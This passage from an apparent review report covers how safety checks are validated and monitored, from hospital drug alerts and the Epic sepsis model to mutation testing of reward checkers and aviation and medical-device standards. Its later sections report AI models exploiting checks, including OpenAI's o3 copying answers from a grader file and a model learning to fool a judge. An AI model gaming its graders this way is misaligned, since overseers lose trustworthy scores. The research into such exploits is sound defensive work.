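Clinical staff commonly override most alerts. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites an override rate of 73% in large South Korean hospitals and 62% to 95% in other countries. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software raised 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

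An override can be correct, because the doctor may have information that the software lacks. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in US primary care, of which doctors accepted 40%. Reviewers judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it may not be typical. If it were, doctors would have wrongly dismissed about 19% of all the alerts. In the Saudi study, drug allergy alerts were among those that staff most often overrode wrongly, so frequent minor warnings may lead people to dismiss serious ones.

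Override rates don't include dangerous orders that never triggered an alert, which reviewers have to find in patients' charts. They also don't measure how much harm the alerts prevented, since an accepted alert may have changed a harmless order. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites evidence that decision support reduces medication errors and harm, but notes that fixed rules often miss errors that depend on a combination of facts about a patient.

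### Combining rules with language models

*A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* combines a language model with strict rules written by clinical experts to look for mistakes in giving epinephrine (adrenaline). Two physicians independently reviewed 300 ambulance charts for comparison. The combined system was 97.9% accurate at identifying overdoses and 91.6% accurate at identifying delays, much better than language models alone. But accuracy can be misleading when errors are rare. If only 2% of charts contained an overdose, a system that never reported one would be 98% accurate.

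Rules can also check a language model's advice before anyone sees it. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (2026), Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran built five rule-based gates that check for faults such as missing information, improper tool use and advice that exceeds the model's authority. The gates repair a faulty answer where possible and can otherwise block it or refer the case to a clinician.

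The researchers tested the gates on 2,935 scenarios based on patients at three US hospitals. Without the gates, 24.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers broke the safety rules. With the gates and a clinician available, no rule-breaking answer reached the user, but 2.4% did when no clinician was available.

These rates measure compliance with the rules, not whether the medical advice was right. An emergency physician reviewed 30 answers that the gates had allowed and judged five potentially harmful, including two that could have been catastrophic. The five included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true rate of harmful answers could be anywhere from 7% to 34%, but the gates were not designed to catch errors of this kind.

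The gates were most useful for weaker models, whose answers often broke the rules. They delivered more than 99% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fewer than half of those from the weakest model. As models improve, errors in medical reasoning may make up more of the remaining danger, and the gates would do little to stop them. People or other models could help with these. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists working with a language model detected serious errors 1.5 times as well as pharmacists working alone.

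### The Epic sepsis model

Learned warning systems can also lose accuracy when moved to a new hospital. In 2018, the medical records company Epic Systems released a statistical model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

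Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap between these results and Epic's own tests. One is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the warning may come too late to be useful.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time, the results were consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

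Even the new version raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's alarm threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At one site, the analysis left out 30% of sepsis cases because the patients became ill within an hour of arriving and had no blood count for the model to use.

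The reference standard in this study was a written rule called Sepsis-3. A patient counts as having sepsis if they show signs of organ failure around the time doctors take a sample to test for infection and start antibiotics. The rule therefore misses patients with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the sample and the antibiotics, which helps the alert count as correct.

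This could have favoured the new version, because doctors saw its alerts while the old version ran silently. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. But all four systems had previously used the old version's alerts, so their earlier rates were also subject to this influence.

### When outcomes can validate a check

Outcomes such as death could provide a more independent test because they do not depend on how a rule or model defines the disease, but treatment can change them. Suppose 100 patients would die without early treatment and a model correctly flags 80 of them. The table shows how accurate the model would appear if it were judged only by the deaths.

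| Flagged patients saved by treatment | Deaths | Deaths that the model had flagged | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 72 | 28 | 8 | 29% |

When an alert leads to treatment that saves a patient, it counts as a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate the more lives its alerts save. The same would be true of a written rule. Running a model silently keeps its alerts from changing treatment, but doctors still treat patients they are worried about. Outcomes are therefore most useful for judging individual predictions when treatment has little effect or when doctors' decisions do not depend on the prediction.

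### What a randomised trial would add

A retrospective comparison can show what a model would have flagged, but not how doctors would have responded. In the Swedish chest pain study, only 21 of the 243 patients whose blocked arteries the model detected had an angiogram within 90 minutes, so there was room for faster treatment. But doctors also correctly ignored most of the false alarms that the written criteria would have raised, so in practice the criteria caused less unnecessary treatment than would be expected from their error rate.

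Randomly assigning patients to care with or without a model should make the two groups alike in other ways, so a difference in deaths would show the effect of using the model, including how doctors respond to it. The ARISE trial in Taiwan randomly assigned patients in this way to test a model that detects ST-elevation heart attacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that the trial included 43,234 patients and that using the model cut the median time from arrival to reopening the artery from 96 minutes to 82.

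*AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* notes that this comparison rests on just 145 patients, and that the trial did not analyse all patients in their assigned groups, which may have favoured the model. The trial concerned heart attacks with ST elevation, so it does not show whether patients benefit when a model finds the blocked arteries that the written criteria miss.

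Testing whether using the model saves lives would take a very large trial. In the Swedish data, the model found 136 more blocked arteries than the criteria did, or one more for every 180 patients with chest pain. If earlier treatment saved one in 20 of the patients with these additional blockages, using the model would save one life for every 3,600 people tested. A smaller trial could measure damage to the heart muscle instead of deaths. It should also count unnecessary emergency procedures and follow everyone who enters the trial, including patients whom neither the criteria nor the model flags.

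## How checks are validated, monitored and replaced

Engineers test a check by giving it outputs whose correctness they already know. They need to repeat the test as the system changes, because error rates measured on old outputs may not hold for new ones. Safety standards require similar work on the whole system, along with a written argument that the results are good enough.

### Planting known faults

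In mutation testing, engineers take a correct output, introduce a fault and see whether the check rejects the result. Software developers have long evaluated unit tests this way. For example, they change "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a working program and rerun its tests. If every test still passes, either the tests have a gap or the change doesn't affect what the program does, and someone has to find out which.

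A check that rejected everything would catch every planted fault, so engineers also need to run it on correct outputs. To test an answer checker, they can write the reference answer in several equivalent forms, all of which it should accept. When Xin did this with widely used maths checkers, the share of equivalent forms the checkers accepted varied by 41 percentage points. Their handling of spaces affected the results more than their handling of mathematics.

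Suppose engineers plant 300 faults in correct outputs and also run the check on 200 outputs that they know are right.

| Test | Errors by the check | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Accepts 15 of 300 | 5% | About 3% to 8% |
| Correct outputs | Rejects 12 of 200 | 6% | About 3% to 10% |

If the check catches all 300 faults, its true miss rate could still be above zero. A check with a miss rate of q catches 300 independent faults in a row with probability (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when q is 0.99%, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need to test about 3,000 faults without a miss.

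The calculation assumes that the faults are independent. If the engineers made 30 slight variations on each of ten ideas, the check may catch or miss all 30 variations on an idea together. The 300 faults then provide evidence closer to that of ten independent faults, for which the upper limit is 26%.

The limit also applies only to faults like those planted. Thaman's measurements of how often models exploit checks had the same problem. Thaman detected no exploits by two Claude models on the standard tasks, which gave an upper limit of 1.3% on their exploit rates. On harder versions of the tasks, their observed rates were 1.2% and 1.8%, although the samples were small.

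### Faults that the tests did not include

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, shows how much the result of testing a checker depends on the choice of faults. The two benchmarks test AI agents that operate everyday apps and business software. Abrich edited correct runs so that work was missing or a value was wrong, and the benchmarks' checkers rejected all 252 runs whose outcomes became incorrect. If those runs were independent, the miss rate for such faults would be below about 1.2%.

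The checkers did much worse when Abrich left the requested work intact and added something nobody had asked for. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers who owe money for a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, and the run still passed because the tests matched each request to a coworker but never counted the requests. When run once after the form was submitted, WorkArena's form checker passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. A script on the web page was supposed to record such changes, but submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the record.

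A run that makes a duplicate payment request earns the same reward as a correct run, so training would not discourage the duplicate. An audit for suspiciously high rewards would also miss it.

Abrich confirmed each error by examining the stored data separately. Repeating the last action in 48 AppWorld tasks produced 39 passes, but in 33 of them the repeat added no new records, so Abrich counted only the other six as errors. Someone who looked only at the checker's verdicts might have reported a miss rate of 81% (39 of 48).

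Abrich chose the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the results do not show how common such gaps are. Fuzzing relies less on people anticipating each fault, because a program generates large numbers of test inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing a check before training by running a strict and a permissive version on the same inputs and inspecting the cases where they disagree. This can reveal unexpected faults, but not those that both versions miss.

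### Measuring errors on current outputs

Planted faults may differ from the mistakes a system makes, and those mistakes change as the system improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a checker that had no answer key. The checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

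Developers can follow such changes by regularly sampling accepted and rejected outputs. Suppose a checker accepts 9,000 of a model's latest 10,000 answers. Reviewers examine 200 accepted answers and find ten wrong, then examine 200 rejected answers and find 60 right. Applied to all 10,000 answers, these rates give the following estimates:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
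| Right answers | 8,550 | 300 | 8,850 |
| Wrong answers | 450 | 700 | 1,150 |

The checker accepted 39% of the wrong answers, even though its precision is 95%. If that rate was only 10% at the start of training, the model may have learned to exploit the checker, or it may have stopped making the mistakes that were easy to catch. Reviewers would have to read the accepted wrong answers to find out which.

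Developers also need a second score that is never used in training, such as one from held-out tests like SpecBench's. That score gradually becomes less reliable if they use it to choose between model versions, because picking the highest-scoring version also selects for noise in the score, an effect called regressional Goodhart.

### What researchers should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol so that readers can compare training experiments that use different checks. Its main items are:

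| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| The check | Its version, its settings, how it extracts answers, how many outputs it can judge and which grader produced the final results |
| Its errors | Both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, any pattern in the errors, and how often the check returns no valid verdict |
| Training | A trusted score alongside the reward, the final version as well as the best one, and the variation between random seeds |
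| Evaluation | Results from more than one model family, comparison runs with random rewards, and benchmarks newer than the model |
| Data | Whether anyone audited the reference answers, together with the check's published verdicts and code |

Several of these items would have exposed problems described earlier. Reporting the final version, for example, would have made the collapse in Huang and colleagues' experiment obvious. Random-reward runs would show when a Qwen model was improving for reasons unrelated to the check.

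The protocol is too new for anyone to know whether studies that follow it reach more reliable conclusions. It also requires someone to label outputs by a more reliable method at least twice during training.

### Repairing a check

Some repairs are simple once the fault is found. Abrich added a rule to the dinner task that required exactly one new payment request for each coworker who owed money, and a similar rule to a task about queuing songs. The new rules rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed the 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, and neither version of the tests caught it.

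Thaman's changes to tool-use tasks mostly restricted the model's access to files. They cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in task success. In one task, which required finding certain records in a 50-megabyte log, OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a grader file in two steps. The honest method took about eight. Once Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly. Limiting file access alone reduced exploits by 36.9%, stricter format checks and protected grading files together reduced them by 41.5%, and the full set of changes reduced them by 87.7%.

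The rates count only exploits that Thaman's automatic rules recognised. To check the rules, Thaman read 50 runs they had not flagged and found no exploits. This implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6% of unflagged runs contained an exploit. That limit is far above 0.8%, so some models may have switched to exploits that the rules did not recognise.

Repairing a check can introduce new errors. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair coding tasks were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Engineers should therefore run every repaired check on correct outputs as well as on the case that prompted the repair.

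Repairs to judging models may not last either. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers retrained a judge on the short strings that had fooled it, which prevented all eight training collapses seen with the original judge. A new search then found other strings that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

When engineers replace a check, they can run the old and new versions on the same outputs for a time and review every disagreement. This shows whether a change in scores comes from the system or from the check. Epoch AI made this distinction by rerunning some earlier models after it revised FrontierMath. Faults planted to test the old check remain useful for testing its replacement, but engineers should add some new faults, because the replacement may have been designed around the old ones.

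### When checks fail together

Two checks that each miss 5% of faults will together miss only 0.25% if their errors are independent. If they miss the same faults, together they still miss 5%, and the second check adds nothing. Engineers can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same 300 planted faults. If each check misses 15, then with independent errors fewer than one fault on average should get past both. If 12 get past both, the checks share a weakness.

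Checks can fail together because they rely on the same data. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes automatically generated tasks in which an agent works across several applications. Of 135 final checks, 76 referred only to values computed during the same run. If the agent enters a wrong price in a spreadsheet and copies it to an invoice, such a check may accept both because they match. In one test with 17,857 planted changes, about a third went undetected, even though the researchers also compared the results with reference solutions.

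Judging models can share weaknesses even when different companies build them. The nine judges discussed earlier, for example, were worth only about two independent votes. Gupta and Joshi also review an experiment in which a model trained with a reasoning judge learned to fool the stronger judge that supplied the second score. Its answers then won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. A second score from another language model is therefore weaker evidence than one from a different kind of check, such as running code or measuring an outcome.

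People can also pass on the same assumptions. A separate Lean kernel had the same bug as the official one because its developers had copied part of the design. An outside reviewer who works only from the developer's list of hazards is unlikely to notice one that is missing. Reviewers are more useful if they write their own list before reading the developer's.

### What safety standards ask for

Three standards cover much of this work for road vehicles. ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken, as when a camera works as designed but cannot detect a pedestrian in low sunlight. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in vehicles, including their training and test data. UL 4600 covers autonomous products, including driverless cars, and requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

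Aviation has no equivalent standard in force for machine learning, and some of its established checks do not suit neural networks. Aviation engineers normally measure how much of a program's code their tests exercise. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), this measure is uninformative for a neural network because every input exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%.

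The engineering bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Unlike ASTM F3269, which concerns runtime monitors, it covers the development of the learned component itself. In August 2025, the two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A supplement on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

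UL 4600 calls for an assessor who is independent of the developers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, requires applicants to test a model on data that is separate from its training data and representative of real operating conditions. In a summary of its approach, EASA (2026) adds that a software tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Errors shared by the tool and its verifier would weaken that exemption, so "independently" needs careful interpretation.

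**Operating limits.** All these standards and regulators expect developers to state the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. EASA also limits how dangerous a failure may be. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B, and will accept only models that learned from labelled examples before entering service. The neural networks that flew the X-62A learned by reinforcement, so they fall outside those limits. In June 2026, EASA opened for comment a proposed revision that would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, but it has not yet taken effect.

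The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the agency's work with Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, on a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network is at level D and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so the FAA could work out, without much risk, what evidence to require.

The three road standards also cover monitoring after release. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect a drop in performance, a change in incoming data, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

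UL 4600 requires developers to update the safety case when the product changes. Under EASA's guidance, a change to the hardware or software that runs a model triggers an analysis of which evidence engineers need to produce again, and an earlier approval does not automatically carry over. Both EASA and the FAA start with models that stop learning before they enter service, so the system in use stays the same as the one engineers tested, although the conditions around it can still change.

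### Planned updates to medical devices

A manufacturer generally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a software change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This could discourage useful updates to learned systems, which developers can often improve by retraining. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) therefore allows a manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes with its original application. The plan describes the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

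For example, the maker of a model that detects blocked arteries might plan to retrain it with data from more hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least 80% of blocked arteries and clear at least 93% of other patients in a separate test. The plan would not cover a version for children. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change needs a new application.

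Such a plan is a written check on models that do not exist yet, so it can fail in the same ways as other checks. If the manufacturer retrains the model 20 times and releases the version that scores best on one set of patients, part of that score will be luck. A stronger plan would retest the chosen version on new patients. It would also set a date for reviewing the thresholds, since medical practice and the mix of patients change.

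### A safety case with one claim

A real safety case contains many linked claims. The car monitor from the theory section, which brakes for a stationary obstacle, can illustrate one.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry roads at up to 20 metres per second, the monitor stops the car before it reaches a stationary obstacle |
| Argument | A car that responds within half a second and slows by at least 5 metres per second every second stops within 50 metres, and the monitor acts at 50 metres |
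| Evidence | A proof of the calculation, brake tests on new and worn cars, measured response times, and 300 test runs towards obstacles at known distances |
| Event that withdraws the claim | Any car in the fleet brakes more weakly or responds more slowly than the argument assumes on a dry road |

If that event occurred, the company would lower the cars' speed limit or stop using them until engineers had restored the evidence. The company should be able to detect the event before anyone crashes. In this case, each car could record its response time and deceleration whenever it brakes hard.

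Writing out the argument also makes missing assumptions easier to find. This argument doesn't allow for errors in measuring distance. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 2 metres, the monitor acts at 48 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 16 km/h. The company would need a larger margin, evidence about the sensor's accuracy and another event that would lead it to withdraw the claim.

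Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* describes a method for judging the company's own safety case, called the Case Credibility Assessment. It examines whether the arguments are sound and the evidence for them is credible, and then whether the company has put the process into practice properly. Waymo also expects a safety case to justify its acceptance criteria as well as show that the cars meet them. The company reassesses readiness when it begins driving in a new city or adds a new type of vehicle.

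These are sensible questions, but Waymo both wrote and answers them. The post describes the method but not its results, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often an assessment has led Waymo to reject evidence or delay a launch. An independent assessor with access to the underlying data could provide a stronger test.

### Whether following a standard reduces harm

A company can meet every requirement of a standard and still have an unsafe product, because the standard may leave out an important danger. UL 4600, for example, does not set a maximum crash rate. EASA expects its proposed detailed rules on trustworthy AI to "maintain the current level of safety", but nobody can test this until companies have used the rules for some time.

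Even then, the standard's effect on safety would be hard to isolate. Companies that adopt a voluntary standard early may already be more careful than others. Commercial flying became much safer under earlier software standards, but engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved. Comparing companies or countries that adopted the same standard at different times would help, although serious accidents may be too rare to show a difference.

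Mutation testing could show more quickly whether a standard helps engineers find faults that can cause deaths or injuries, though it would not measure those harms directly. Researchers could plant the same faults in several copies of a system and randomly assign teams to assess them either by following the standard or by using their usual methods. They would record how many faults each team found, how many sound features it wrongly flagged and how long it took.
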